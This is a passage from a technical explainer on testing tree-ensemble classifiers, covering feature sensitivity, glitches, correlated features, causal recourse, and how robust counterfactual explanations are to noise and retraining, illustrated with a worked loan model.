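This also explains why the exact scan is so much easier than checking sensitivity. The scan holds the input's other features fixed, so the program only has to try the switch in both positions. Checking sensitivity requires searching through all the values the other features could take.

Varshney and colleagues' tool, SViM, builds on the solver method of Kantchelian and colleagues. It gives the solver two copies of the model, one for each input, and requires the inputs to agree on every feature that may not change. Much of its speed comes from removing parts of the model that can't make the two outputs differ. If only income may change, Tree 2 of the loan model gives the same output in both copies because it tests only debt, so the solver can look for a difference in Trees 1 and 3 alone.

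The researchers compared SViM with two other tools on 1,290 two-class problems. Each problem concerned one feature of one model and used one of three gaps. SViM was on average about 5 times as fast as Ahmad and colleagues' tool and about 8 times as fast as an adapted version of the older solver method. It finished every problem within an hour, while the other two ran out of time on 205 and 153 problems, respectively. Allowing up to five features to change didn't slow SViM down, because fewer features then had to match. No tested model had both 800 trees and a depth of 8, the maximum size given in the abstract. The models with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and those of depth 8 had only 60 trees.

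### Examples that resemble real people

A solver can return very strange inputs. For a model of the adult income data, the first pair that showed sensitivity to sex described an 86-year-old who worked 99 hours a week without pay and had both large capital gains and large capital losses. The model does treat the man and the woman in this pair differently, but such a person is unlikely to exist.

SViM can keep its examples closer to the data in two ways. It can prefer common values for each feature, multiplying their frequencies as if the features were independent. It can also learn boxes that contain no data, each defined by up to three features, and exclude them from the search. With both methods, the average distance between the examples and the data fell from 0.57 to 0.17.

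The new pair for sex described a 46-year-old who worked 50 hours a week in a craft or repair job, with no capital gains or losses. This is much more believable, but both inputs list the person's family relationship as "Husband", including the one where the sex is female. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed often causes this kind of contradiction, and starting closer to the data doesn't prevent it.

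### How much of the input space is sensitive?

A model counts as sensitive whether its class can flip in one cell or in almost all of them. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore count the cells where a flip is possible. In the loan model, changing income alone can flip the class in six of the nine cells, those with debt above 10. Changing debt alone can also flip it in six, those with income up to 60.

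Although the counts are equal, the six cells for income cover 80% of the input space and the six for debt cover 60%. The share of applicants affected may differ from these figures because it depends on where applicants fall in that space.

Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, uses a slightly different rule. It counts a cell if crossing at most d thresholds of the chosen feature can change the model's output by more than a gap G, even if the class stays the same. With d = 1 and G = 2 in the loan model, six cells count for income and none for debt, because crossing one debt threshold changes the sum by at most 2. If G is 1.9, eight cells count for each feature. The result can depend a lot on G, so it makes sense to try several values.

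XCount splits the problem by the chosen feature. For each pair of intervals that are close enough, it removes the branches that no longer apply and subtracts one version of the trees from the other. It stores the result as a decision diagram, a compact flow chart that makes counting easy. The same cell can appear in several of these smaller problems, so XCount estimates the number of different cells from random samples. The settings used in the experiments guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, an estimate within 10% of the true count.

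Counting is much harder than finding a single example. Naik and colleagues tried 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and allowed half an hour and 4 GB of memory for each. XCount solved 1,552, and the next best method solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems whose models had more than 400 thresholds. Counting is probably not yet feasible for a typical forest with hundreds of deep trees.

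Another experiment tested whether L1 regularisation reduces the number of sensitive cells. L1 regularisation penalises large leaf values during training, which discourages the model from fitting noise. The experiment used small models trained on the adult income data with four levels of this penalty. To keep the counts comparable, it divided the input space at the thresholds of all four models. The number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

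This is encouraging, but it may be weaker evidence about decisions than it seems. The penalty shrinks the leaf values, which makes it harder for any change to exceed a fixed gap, which was 0.5 in this test. Halving every output in the loan model would leave all the decisions the same, but the count for income with d = 1 and G = 2 would fall from six to zero. Counting only changes of class would avoid this problem.

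### Glitches

The distance to the nearest flip doesn't show what happens beyond it. The extra tree that adds 3 to the sum for incomes between 53 and 54 cuts P2's single-feature distance to 0.01. P2's sum rises from −1 to 2 inside this band and then falls back to −1, so the boundary looks like a mistake. In the original model, an applicant with an income of 59 and the same debt also has a distance of 0.01, but that boundary doesn't look like a mistake, because the applicant gets the loan at any income above 60.

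Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such an oscillation a glitch. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, a glitch is a set of three inputs that differ in one feature, where the middle input's output is either higher or lower than both of the others. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs. For P2, both jumps are 3 and the outer inputs can be as little as 0.01 apart, so the magnitude is about 300. A band ten times as wide would have a magnitude of about 30.

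The original loan model has no glitches, because a higher income never lowers the sum and a higher debt never raises it.

For one input, the exact scan can find glitches if it continues past the first flip. With the extra tree, a full scan of P2's income would show refusal up to 53, approval from 53 to 54, refusal again from 54 to 60, and approval above 60. Finding a glitch anywhere in the input space is harder, and Chandra and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their solver-based tool, Vikriti, handled most of the models they tested within about an hour and a half, including some with 1,000 trees.

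A nearby flip is not always a sign of trouble, so distance alone can't show which flips are suspicious. In a published boosted model, an existing verifier found flips close to 258 of 2,200 test inputs. For 35 of these, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a boundary was to be expected. For 137, all the nearby training examples had the same class. The other 86 had too little data nearby to judge.

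One glitch was in a model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. As the average number of dents in the cell outlines rose, the predicted risk dropped sharply within a tiny range and then jumped back up. More dents usually mean a higher risk, and three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was an anomaly. But the glitch appeared for one particular combination of the other features, which may not match any real patient.

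Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, so an engineer learns little about a model just from knowing that it has one. The engineer would do better to start with the largest glitches and check whether any real inputs are close to them.

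## What does scoring one feature at a time miss?

Suppose P1, who has an income of 35 and a debt of 25, can't earn more than 55 or bring the debt below 15. At an income of 55 the loan model's sum is −1, and at a debt of 15 it is −1.5, so the bank refuses either way. The exact scan correctly finds that neither feature alone can flip the decision. But the bank would approve P1 with an income just above 40 and a debt of 20, which is a distance of only 0.15 from P1's current position.

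Two features can therefore each have a perfect score on their own and still be weak as a pair. The freezing cost does show this pair's weakness, because freezing either feature leaves P1 with no counterfactual.

### Columns that carry the same information

Copies of a feature cause a similar problem. Suppose a forest consists of ten stumps, which are trees with only one split. Each stump votes −1 or +1, and the bank approves if the sum is above 0. Five stumps split on annual income and five on monthly income, which is the same feature in different units. For an applicant with a low income, the sum is −10. Raising one column changes five votes and brings the sum to 0, which is still a refusal. Raising both brings it to +10, and the bank approves. Although the forest uses only income, each income column looks perfectly robust when scored alone, because changing just that column can't reverse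 the refusal.

Freezing costs still work here, but they fail with a third copy. With nine stumps, three on each copy, the sum starts at −9, rises to −3 if one copy changes, and reaches +3 if two do. No copy can flip the decision alone, so each has a perfect single-feature score. Each also has a freezing cost of zero, because changing the other two is enough. Only the change frequency would show a problem, since every nearest counterfactual changes two of the copies.

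When two columns are identical, the training method affects how a model divides its splits between them. According to a tutorial in the XGBoost documentation, each tree in a random forest chooses between the two at random, so about half the trees use each column. Boosted trees tend to settle on one column, because later trees concentrate on what earlier trees have not yet learned. That column may then get a low score and its copy a perfect score, even though nobody could really change one column without changing the other.

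Columns that are merely correlated behave in much the same way. At each split, scikit-learn's random forest considers only a random subset of the features, about five if there are 30. If the strongest column isn't among them, the tree can use a correlated one instead. Different trees therefore get similar information from different columns, so changing one column leaves most of the votes unchanged. In an example from scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies breast cancer data with about 97% accuracy, but shuffling the columns one at a time suggests that none of them matters.

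Even mild correlation between features can make a ranking of them less accurate. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, created two datasets with 50 features each, one with independent features and one where the typical correlation between two features was about 0.2. They trained four kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and a fourth method. With independent features, the rankings matched the true order almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and agreement was negative in some of the 500 repetitions.

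The experiment did not include counterfactual scores, and it took the true order of the features from the formula that generated the data. A forest may rely on a feature that the formula hardly uses, and an accurate description of the forest would then count as a mistake. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences between the scores of correlated features.

### Changes that can't happen

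Changing one feature while its correlates stay fixed can also make a model look more fragile than it is. An interest-free loan of £12,000 over 12 months has repayments of £1,000 a month. A scan of the repayment feature might test £200 a month with the same amount and term, a combination no applicant could have. The forest's prediction there is arbitrary, and if it differs from the original prediction, the feature gets a low robustness score because of an impossible case.

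Using an isolation forest, or searching near the data as SViM does, can keep a search away from regions with little training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a different requirement. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class and the model assigns that class to every point on the path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket of its class that contains no correctly classified training example.

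To look for such pockets, they drew a ball around each tested input that reached the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They filled the ball with random points and linked neighbouring points that the model assigned to the other class. Then they checked which groups of linked points connected to a real example, searching further out where necessary.

| Data and model | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
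|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 27% |

The forests had 200 trees. On a fourth dataset, of iris flowers, 41% of the inputs had an unjustified counterfactual nearby.

Three search methods mostly avoided the pockets of unjustified counterfactuals on the two real-world datasets. Laugel and colleagues tested them only on inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. With random forests, 84% to 100% of the results were justified on house prices and 94% to 98% on reoffending. The lowest figure, 63%, came from the iris data. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest point, did slightly worse than a method that prefers points the model classifies with confidence. An exact search for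 the nearest counterfactual may be even more likely to land in a pocket, because it always returns the closest point, even if a safer one is further away.

A justified counterfactual can still lie beyond a spurious boundary. In the loan model with the extra tree that adds 3 for incomes between 53 and 54, P2 would get the loan at (53.5, 25). The bank also approves every point on a path from there that lowers the debt to 15 and then the income to 50. If the approved applicant at (50, 15) repaid, the counterfactual is justified, even though the 53-to-54 income band exists only because of a few odd cases.

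Moving correlated columns together avoids both missing weak points and reporting impossible ones. If a formula links the columns, the exact scan still works. For example, each threshold on monthly income corresponds to a value of annual income, so the program can merge the two lists of thresholds and change both columns at once. If the link is looser, someone has to decide how far to move the second column when the first one moves.

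### The causal objection

In real life, changing one thing often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactuals can therefore make poor advice. In their example, a person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 needs

salary + 5 × savings

to reach $225,000, and is $25,000 short. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to their savings, and together these are exactly enough.

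The same thing could happen to P1. If each extra 2 of income lets P1 pay off 1 of debt, an income of 45 brings the debt down to 20 and P1 gets the loan. That takes a rise of 0.10 in income, while the single-feature distance is 0.25. For P3, at (35, 15), the error could go the other way. If each extra 1 of income leads to an extra 1 of mortgage debt, P3 reaches an income of 41 with a debt of 21, and the bank still refuses. P3 would have to earn more than 60, so the single-feature distance of 0.05 is much too small.

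Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people in the German credit data. They measured how much each person had to change as a range-scaled distance, counting only the features that people change deliberately. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required 39% more change on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. These figures depend on the causal model being right. The researchers assumed which of four features affect which others, and estimated the strength of the effects with linear regression. In practice the right model is seldom known, and *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is about advice in that situation.

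Changing one feature at a time can be justified when the goal is to test the model rather than advise applicants. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever causes the real features. An engineer can therefore change one number and leave the rest alone without knowing how salaries and savings are related.

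Auditors can work in the same way. In *XAudit* (2022), an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a feature such as pen marks on X-rays queries it with pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the model's outputs differ for at least 1% of all such pairs, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one of them.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, one that ignores the links between features and one that respects them, and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. To find genes that affect a drug response, they prefer the version that respects the links, because the model is only a means of learning about biology. For loan applicants, they prefer the version that ignores them. In their test on LendingClub data, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average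 one by one, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when that version ranked the features.

Scoring one feature at a time assumes that applicants can change each feature without affecting the rest, which Karimi and colleagues dispute. It shows which inputs change the model's prediction, but not which changes applicants can achieve. Which distance to use for a robustness score probably depends on whether the applicant's circumstances actually change. A lie or a typing error on the form can alter the stated income and nothing else, so the ordinary single-feature distance is the right one. A pay rise can affect other features too, so it requires a causal model, or at least changing the linked features together.

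### How many features have to change?

Finding the smallest number of features that must change to flip a decision is a direct way to detect interactions. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, call this number the robustness of the decision. For P1, the robustness is 1 with the full feature ranges and 2 with the limits of 55 and 15.

Their method first turns the forest into a logical circuit. It starts with a formula for each tree, such as "income above 40" for Tree 1's vote to approve, and combines these into a formula for the majority using a sorting network. This is a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put the larger of two values first. If a yes vote is 1 and a no vote is 0, the larger value is 1 when either vote is yes, and the smaller is 1 when both are. A comparator can therefore take two formulas, A and B, and output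 "A or B" and "A and B". The network's second output is true exactly when at least two trees approve, so it is the formula for an approval in the loan model with hard voting.

For each decision, the method then derives a condition that uses only the applicant's own values and describes what keeps the decision in place. With the full ranges, P1's refusal is certain only while "income at most 40 **and** debt above 20" holds. With the limits, either fact is enough, so the condition is "income at most 40 **or** debt above 20". The program counts from the bottom up:

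- Breaking a single fact takes 1 change.
- Breaking an "and" takes the smaller of its two sides' counts, because one broken side is enough.
- Breaking an "or" takes the sum of the two counts, because both sides must break.

This gives 1 for P1 with the full ranges and 1 + 1 = 2 with the limits. The sum is correct only if the two sides of an "or" never share a feature. Otherwise, one change might break both sides, and the program would count that change twice. Ji and Darwiche therefore convert the circuit into a form that avoids this, and the conversion is the slow part.

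The tests covered 19 datasets, using forests of 9 to 100 trees with a depth of at most 4. Average robustness ranged from 1.00 to 1.90. Since no decision can score below 1, an average of 1.3 means that at least 70% of decisions flip when a single feature changes. The average was below 1.3 on 13 of the datasets, so a scan of single features would find a flip for most decisions in those datasets. It could still miss the importance of some features, such as those that duplicate each other, and it would miss every decision that needs two changes.

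This number doesn't replace the distance, since a decision has a robustness of 1 whether income must rise by 1 or by 90.

Compiling the circuits for these small, shallow forests took between half a second and 53 minutes per class, and the slowest forest had only 25 trees. Each model has to be compiled only once. After that, the program took less than four seconds per decision on average to find all the ways to flip the decision by changing the fewest features. Forests of hundreds of deep trees are probably too large for this method for now.

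### Formal counterfactual explanations

Another approach gives up the smallest number in return for speed. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation with three parts:

- The **changed set** contains the features that change. No smaller part of it could flip the decision by itself.
- The **witness** is one input with the new class, which differs from the original only in the changed set.
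- The **support** contains features that must keep their original values.

The classifier always predicts the new class when the changed features have the witness's values and the support stays fixed, whatever values the other features take.

Their example is a model that gives class 1 if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true, and an input with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Changing x₂ to 1 gives class 1 as long as x₁ stays at 1, so x₁ is the support and x₃ is free. Changing x₃ to 1 works whatever the other two are, so it needs no support. In the loan model, P2 can cut the debt to 20, but the bank would refuse if income fell to 40 or below, so income is the support. Cutting the debt to 10 leaves income free, which shows that a larger change can hold for a wider range of inputs.

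The program finds the changed set by going through the features one at a time, using a solver to check whether the decision can still flip if the feature keeps its original value. If it can, the feature stays fixed. The features left unfixed at the end form the changed set. A second pass checks which of the fixed features could take any value without affecting the new class. Each pass needs at most one solver call per feature, but the result depends on the order in which the features are checked. One order might lead to a set of three features when changing a single different feature would have been enough.

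Across 21 datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 decisions by XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3 or 4. They compared the results with those of three methods that return a single point.

| Method | Decisions with a counterfactual | Average number of features changed | Formal method changed no more features | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal explanation | 3,755 | 1.97 | – | 2.1 s |
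| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 87% | 0.5 s |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 95% | 5.5 s |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 3,461 | 20.59 | 100% | 41.1 s |

The median time for a formal explanation was half a second. On average, 58% of the features were free, so the guarantee usually covered far more than one point.

Comparing the number of changed features is a little one-sided, because Wachter and colleagues' method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. The formal method does not account for size, so its witness may be far from the original input. The result for DiCE is more informative, because for 23% of its points the solver showed that at least one change was unnecessary.

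Listing every counterfactual that changes the fewest features is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues allowed five minutes per decision, and 428 of the 3,755 searches ran out of time. Half of the completed searches found 19 or fewer counterfactuals, but one found 17,697.

### Which sets to test

Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million sets in all. With twenty thresholds per feature, scanning each feature alone takes 400 predictions per input. Scanning every pair takes about 84,000, slightly fewer than one CoGS run, and scanning every triple takes about 10.6 million. Checking all pairs is therefore practical for a small forest, but a solver is better for larger sets or for forests with hundreds of thresholds per feature.

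The list can be long even when it includes only minimal sets, those in which every change is needed. In Ji and Darwiche's tests, decisions on datasets with up to ten features had fewer than nine minimal sets on average. Decisions on the ionosphere data, which has 34 features, had an average of 778, even though the forest had only 16 trees. The number also depends on the model, since decisions on the thyroid data, which has 21 features, had fewer than four.

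It makes more sense to choose a few groups for a reason. One group could contain everything applicants state about themselves, and another all the columns derived from income. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting by group, such as credit behaviour or demographics, but warn that defining the groups can become a research task in its own right. Correlations can help define them. scikit-learn's example clusters the features by rank correlation and keeps one from each cluster. For a model already in use, an engineer can keep all the columns and test each cluster as a group.

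The report should state whether the group's features can change independently or must change together. Independent changes are suitable for modeling false statements on a form, while real changes in a person's life call for features that change together. It would also be useful to report the share of decisions that flip when one feature changes, when two change, and when more change, and to list the pairs that can flip a decision when neither feature can do so alone.

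For the three refused applicants, with income at most 55, debt at least 15 and free movement, the distances would be:

| What may change | P1 | P2 | P3 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | none | none | 0.05 | 1/3 |
| Debt alone | none | 0.10 | none | 1/3 |
| Income and debt | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3/3 |

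## Do the counterfactuals and the scores survive noise and retraining?

"Robustness" can mean two things here. A decision is robust if only a large change to the input flips it, and the feature scores measure this kind of robustness. A counterfactual is robust if it keeps its class when, for example, the applicant's finances or the bank's model changes.

A model's decisions can be robust to changes in the input even if its counterfactuals fail after retraining. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income above 40, and an applicant earns 20. The applicant's distance from the threshold is 0.20, so the decision is fairly robust. The bank tells the applicant to aim for 41, then retrains its model, and the threshold moves to 42. When the applicant reaches 41, the bank still refuses. The counterfactual has failed, although the original distance has only changed from 0.20 to 0.22.

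Nearest counterfactuals are fragile because they always lie right at a decision boundary. Otherwise, the point could move closer to the input and keep its new class, so it wouldn't be the nearest. P1's counterfactual at (41, 20) lies at two boundaries, and the bank would refuse it if the income threshold rose to 42 or the debt threshold fell to 19.

### When the applicant's own numbers shift

Virgolin and Fracaros, who designed the CoGS search, studied what happens when people's feature values end up different from those in their counterfactual. They define robustness separately for the features that the counterfactual changes and for those it leaves unchanged.

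For the changed features, they define a setback as a shift back towards the original values, up to a stated maximum for each feature and never larger than the change itself. Any setback invalidates a nearest counterfactual, because the resulting point is closer to the input and would otherwise have been the nearest one. But the applicant can always recover by making up the lost ground, since the search had already permitted that change. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore look for the counterfactual with the smallest total of

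distance from the input + largest possible setback.

P2, at (52, 25), can raise income at a distance of 0.08 or cut debt at a distance of 0.10. If income might fall 5 short of the plan and debt might end up 1 too high, the totals are 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, so cutting debt becomes the better choice. It leaves P2 less to make up after a setback, but the counterfactual can still fail. If P2's debt ends up at 21, the bank still refuses until P2 pays off the last 1.

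A counterfactual is vulnerable in the features it leaves unchanged if some shift in them, within the stated limits, returns it to the original class. Suppose P2 cuts the debt to 20 and keeps an income of 52, but that income could end up anywhere from 37 to 67. The bank would refuse at 40 or below, a tenth of this range. Virgolin and Fracaros's score is the share of random shifts that leave the counterfactual's class unchanged, so P2 would score about 0.9. These failures can be permanent because the person may be unable to reverse the shift, as in their example of inflation.

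They used only 64 random shifts per counterfactual. If 1% of the possible shifts flip the class, a sample of 64 includes none of those shifts more than half the time. They chose sampling because they treat the model as a black box. An engineer with access to the trees could do better, because the possible shifts form a box-shaped region, and Chen and colleagues' clique method can prove that the model assigns the same class throughout such a region.

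The experiments covered five datasets, on credit risk, income, house prices, garment workers' productivity and reoffending. Virgolin and Fracaros set by hand how far each feature might shift. For example, savings could end up 10% above or below the plan, and a court delay could add up to two years to a defendant's age. They then checked how often an ordinary search found the same counterfactual as one that accounted for robustness. The table gives the percentages for random forests. Two values count as equal if they differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range.

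| Robustness required for | Credit risk | Income | House price | Productivity | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 42 | 4 | 84 | 57 | 37 |
| Unchanged features | 44 | 40 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| Both | 27 | 0 | 54 | 26 | 6 |

An ordinary search therefore seldom happens to find a robust counterfactual, except on the house-price dataset. Some mismatches may be due to chance, because CoGS is a random search and can return different points even with the same goal.

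Virgolin and Fracaros conclude that robustness is easier to achieve for the changed features than for the unchanged ones. For changed features, the search only has to add the largest setback to the distance, which takes almost no time, whereas unchanged features require extra predictions for every candidate. Part of this advantage comes from the definitions, because changed features count as robust if recovering from a setback takes little further change, while the class has to stay the same when unchanged features are perturbed.

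### Retraining on the same data

Training a forest is partly random, so training twice on the same data gives two different forests. Forel and colleagues used an exact solver to find the nearest counterfactuals for one forest, then tested them on a second forest trained on the same rows. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that the second forest still assigned to the desired class.

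| Dataset | Features | Valid, 100 trees | Valid, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 5 | 92 | 92 |
| Phishing | 30 | 80 | 89 |
| Adult income | 11 | 62 | 59 |
| Student performance | 30 | 39 | 53 |
| German credit | 9 | 35 | 47 |
| Online news | 47 | 32 | 49 |
| Credit card default | 14 | 27 | 39 |
| Spam | 57 | 17 | 24 |

With 100 trees, fewer than half of the counterfactuals survived on five of the eight datasets. Larger forests helped only a little.

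At a given point, a newly trained tree votes for the desired class with some probability p. Once the data are fixed, the trees are independent, so the number of votes for that class among N trees follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and p. At a nearest counterfactual, barely half of the original forest's trees vote for the desired class. If p is also about one half, a retrained forest will predict that class about half the time, however many trees it has.

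Survival rates of 17% or 27% are below 50%, probably because the search compares a huge number of points and picks the closest one where this forest's votes reach a majority. An exact search is very good at finding points that reach a majority only because the random training happened to favour them, and whose true p is below one half.

### A stricter threshold

Forel and colleagues' remedy is to require more than a bare majority. To be valid in a new forest with probability at least 1 − α, a point needs a p that satisfies

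P(more than N/2 of N trees vote for the class) ≥ 1 − α.

The smallest such p is the new threshold. The share of favourable votes in the existing forest is an estimate of the true p at a point, so no further training is necessary. For 100 trees and a 90% chance of survival, the threshold is about 0.57, or 57 votes. A 99% chance requires 62 votes. With 400 trees, a 90% chance requires only 214 votes, or 53.5%, because the result of a larger vote varies less. Only the threshold changes in the exact solver, and the running time rises slightly.

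This threshold achieved the intended survival rate on every dataset except spam. For spam, Forel and colleagues had to add a safety margin, like that of a confidence interval, because the share of votes is only an estimate. A conventional 95% margin would raise the 57 votes to about 67.

They describe the added distance as "only a small increase" but show it only in graphs, without giving a number. They suggest aiming for an 80% chance of survival as a compromise. The added distance can be much larger in a small forest. If the loan model's three trees used hard voting, P1's counterfactual at (41, 20) would have two of the three votes. A 90% chance of survival would require all three, and the nearest such point is 0.35 from P1 instead of 0.15.

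When Forel and colleagues trained the first forest on 80% of the data and the second on all of it, the simple threshold met its target on five of the eight datasets. Two of the three failures were new, and they were on the smallest datasets, with 395 and 1,000 rows. Adding the safety margin brought all three up to the target.

Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible did not make them much more robust, because a point can resemble the data and still lie close to a decision boundary. Even strict outlier tests left many counterfactuals fragile, although the tests moved them considerably farther from the original inputs.

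The binomial argument doesn't apply to boosted trees, because each one depends on those before it. A bank that uses XGBoost needs another method.

### RobX looks at the surrounding points

Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, propose such a method, called RobX. It measures the stability of a point x from the model's outputs at K random points x′ around it:

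R(x) = mean of M(x′) − standard deviation of M(x′),

where M is the probability of the desired class. A high mean shows that the model is confident about the whole neighbourhood. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises neighbourhoods where the output jumps around. Dutta and colleagues scaled all features to run from 0 to 1, and drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature.

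With the sigmoid probabilities used earlier for the loan model, P1's counterfactual at (41, 20) has an output of 0.73, but its stability is only about 0.05 because the outputs around it average about 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.28. An applicant at (75, 10) has a stability of about 0.88.

RobX starts from a counterfactual that another method has found and tests whether its stability reaches a threshold τ. If it does not, the program:

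1. finds the nearest rows of the dataset that do pass the test
2. moves the counterfactual towards each of these rows in small steps, until it passes
3. returns whichever of the resulting points is closest to the original input.

If (75, 10) were the only stable row and τ were 0.65, P1's counterfactual would lie near (62, 14). That is about 0.49 from P1, more than three times the original distance of 0.15.

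Dutta and colleagues also bound the risk of failure for stable rows of the dataset. If V is the largest standard deviation of a new model's output at such a row, the probability that the new model rejects it is at most

V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

With V = 0.05 and τ = 0.65, this is 10%. However, the proof assumes that a new model's average output at a point is higher than the point's stability, which is close to assuming that the stability measure works. The proof also covers only rows of the dataset, and RobX usually stops before reaching one.

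Dutta and colleagues used XGBoost on German credit and HELOC, a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit. They trained one model on half the training data and tested its counterfactuals on models trained on the other half. FACE, one of the four starting methods, reaches its counterfactual through a chain of neighbouring data rows. Distance is the sum of absolute changes, which here equals the range-scaled distance.

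| Data | Starting method | Distance | Still valid | Distance with RobX | Still valid with RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Feature Tweaking | 0.19 | 18.7% | 1.55 | 100% |
| HELOC | FOCUS | 0.21 | 29.5% | 1.52 | 100% |
| HELOC | Nearest data row | 0.96 | 35.1% | 1.61 | 100% |
| HELOC | FACE | 2.86 | 89.4% | 2.30 | 100% |
| German credit | Feature Tweaking | 0.13 | 55.7% | 2.17 | 92.6% |
| German credit | FOCUS | 0.37 | 65.7% | 2.18 | 96.5% |

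RobX clearly works, but it can greatly increase the distance to the counterfactual. For Feature Tweaking, the distance becomes 8 times as large on HELOC and 17 times as large on German credit, although Dutta and colleagues write that it increases "only slightly" for Feature Tweaking, FOCUS and the nearest row.

In the same experiments, when FOCUS had to reach a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 on HELOC, 92.2% of its counterfactuals survived at a distance of 0.59. They looked less like real applicants than RobX's, and FOCUS sometimes found no counterfactual at very high thresholds. Simply using a stricter threshold still seems preferable for someone who mainly wants a small change that will probably last.

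Forel and colleagues found that RobX did not make counterfactuals robust on the spam data. No public code existed, so they wrote their own version and changed one step they took for a typo. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

### Guarantees from retrained models

A more direct approach is to retrain the model many times and check each candidate counterfactual against the copies. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) does this with a method called BetaRCE. The user specifies which changes to expect, such as new random seeds or resampled training data, and trains 32 models with changes of that kind. The user also chooses a survival probability δ and a confidence level α. BetaRCE accepts a candidate only if there is at least α confidence that a new model of the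 same kind would keep the candidate's class with probability at least δ.

To calculate this confidence, BetaRCE describes the survival probability with a beta distribution, a standard choice for estimating a proportion. It starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which expresses very little prior knowledge. Each model that keeps the class adds 1 to the first parameter, and each that doesn't adds 1 to the second. If all 32 models keep it, the result is Beta(32.5, 0.5), and there is a 95% probability that the true survival probability is above about 0.94. If one model doesn't, that lower limit drops to about 0.88, which is below δ = 0.9, so all 32 must keep the class when α = 0.95.

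The search starts from another method's counterfactual and samples points at increasing distances from it until one passes. It works with any classifier, and Stępka and colleagues tried it on boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Their main results are for neural networks, where the survival rate was at least as high as promised in most tests, but for resampled data on HELOC it was 88% instead of the promised 90%. They attribute this to the confidence level, which allows for occasional misses. The search also tests many candidates against the same 32 models, so another possible cause is that some pass by luck.

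Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also use a set of retrained models, 40 in this case, but query them only once. For each training row, they average the probabilities that the 40 models give to the desired class. They then train a normalising flow (a neural network that estimates how common a point is in the data) to make a separate estimate for each level of this average. The method searches for a nearby point that is common among rows with an average of at least γ. Users can change γ without retraining anything.

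On HELOC with neural networks, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased survival under resampled data from 92.9% to 97.7%, but it also increased the distance from 2.2 to 3.2. BetaRCE reached 79.2% survival at a distance of 1.9. The new method offers no formal guarantee, and Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it only on neural networks and logistic regression. It should work for forests in principle, because the search follows the gradient of the flow rather than the classifier's gradient.

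### Robust to which change?

Each of these methods is designed for a particular kind of model change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, September 2026) tested whether the protection extends to other kinds. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two ordinary ones, then tested them on models altered in eight ways, including small random changes to the model's parameters, resampled data, a new random starting point and a different architecture.

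Robustness to one kind of model change often does not carry over to another. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS, which guards against small changes to a model's parameters, stayed valid under such changes. Only 11% stayed valid when the model was retrained from a new random starting point. The small parameter changes altered fewer than 1% of the models' predictions on average, compared with almost 5% for retraining on resampled data, so they were the easiest test.

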